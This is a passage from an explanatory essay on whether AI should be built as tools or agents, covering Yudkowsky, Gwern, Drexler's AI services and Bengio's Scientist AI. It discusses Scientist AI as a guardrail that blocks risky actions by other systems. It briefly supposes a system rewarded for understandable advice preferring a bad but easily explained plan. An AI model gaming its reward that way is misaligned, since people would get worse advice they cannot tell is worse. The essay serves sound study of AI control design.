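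Yudkowsky replied that most of the difficulty is in the first step. The system would still have to understand what the user wants, predict the results of possible actions, search an enormous number of plans, and explain the best one. If someone asked Deep Blue to justify a move, the full answer would be a tree of billions of positions. Designers could reward a system for advice that people understand, but the system might then favour a bad plan with easily predicted results over a good one that is hard to explain. Yudkowsky argued that building tool AI safely would require much the same expertise as building a safe agent, but he didn't claim that tool AI was a bad idea.

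He also denied that most software waits for approval. A car's computer adjusts the fuel mixture by itself, and trading programs buy and sell far faster than a person can read a recommendation. Falcon is an example from the history of narrow AI. Its slower versions were tools in Karnofsky's sense, but banks had a reason to prefer the one that could have a payment blocked immediately.

The writer Gwern generalised this point in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. If a person takes up a share h of the time needed for a decision, and the AI's part becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

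1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

If h is one half, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed. Removing the person removes this limit. People may also stop adding anything useful. When humans and chess programs competed as teams, people at first improved the results by choosing among the programs' moves, but from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided the games.

Gwern also argues that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find the lowest of 1,024 doses at which a drug works. If it chooses each test, it can halve the range every time and find the answer in ten tests. If it receives results for doses picked at random, it will need more than a thousand results on average.

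Choosing which data to examine or which calculation to run gives a program an advantage, but it can do this without the kind of agency that worries people most, such as the ability to send money or control machines. The economic argument for agents is stronger, since customers often want the task done rather than advice on how to do it. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disasters could slow the shift to agents.

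### AI services and Scientist AI

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler objected that studies of superintelligence had usually imagined a single rational agent, an idea that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. He suggested that very capable AI could instead consist of many services, each with a bounded task. One service might translate documents, another might design circuits, and others might help develop new services. Together they could do almost anything, but none would need broad goals of its own.

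This proposal is the closest of these to narrow AI, and it shares some of its advantages. People can test a translation service on translations and limit what it can access. But a large task usually requires something to coordinate the services, and if a company automates the coordinator too, it may have built a general agent out of narrow parts.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, proposed "Scientist AI" with colleagues in 2025. It would know about many subjects but would only explain observations and answer questions, without pursuing goals in the world. It would also consider several theories instead of trusting the most likely one:

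P(harm) = sum over theories of P(theory, given the data) × P(harm, if the theory is true)

Suppose another AI system proposes an action. A theory with a 90% probability implies a 0.1% chance of harm, and a rival theory with a 10% probability implies a 50% chance. Trusting only the likelier theory gives a risk of 0.1%. Weighting both by their probabilities gives 0.09% + 5%, or about 5.1%. If the limit were 1%, Scientist AI would block the action. Bengio and colleagues hoped to use it as a guardrail like this, as well as for scientific research.

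The calculation is sound, but a real system couldn't consider every theory and might leave out the one that matters. Someone would also have to define harm, as in the proposal for guaranteed safe AI, which Bengio co-wrote. And a system that only makes predictions can still affect the world if people act on its predictions. Gwern's example is Google Maps, whose directions can cause traffic jams when enough drivers follow them.

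General models have since come to dominate the market. By late 2026 companies were selling the same model for programming, office work and medical questions, and increasingly as an agent that completes tasks by itself. This counts against Drexler's picture of a separate system for each task, although many products use a general model for a limited task.

Karnofsky was partly right. Early language models could answer questions on a huge range of subjects while doing very little on their own, so broad ability didn't have to come with agency. But the separation between his two steps also made it easy to turn a tool into an agent. A developer only needed a program that carried out the commands the model wrote and returned the results to the model. Customers wanted agents, much as the economic argument predicted.

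Commercial success shows what people will pay for, not what is safe. Most American clinics, for example, adopted mammography software that brought no measurable benefit. The market's choice therefore doesn't refute the case for limited systems, but anyone who wants them will probably have to give companies a reason to accept less convenience.

One compromise is to have a general model propose an answer and a narrow program check it, as with Claude's proofs about open-source software. This works well for proofs because there are exact rules for what makes one valid. No such checker exists for much of what people want from general models, such as advice about health or business.
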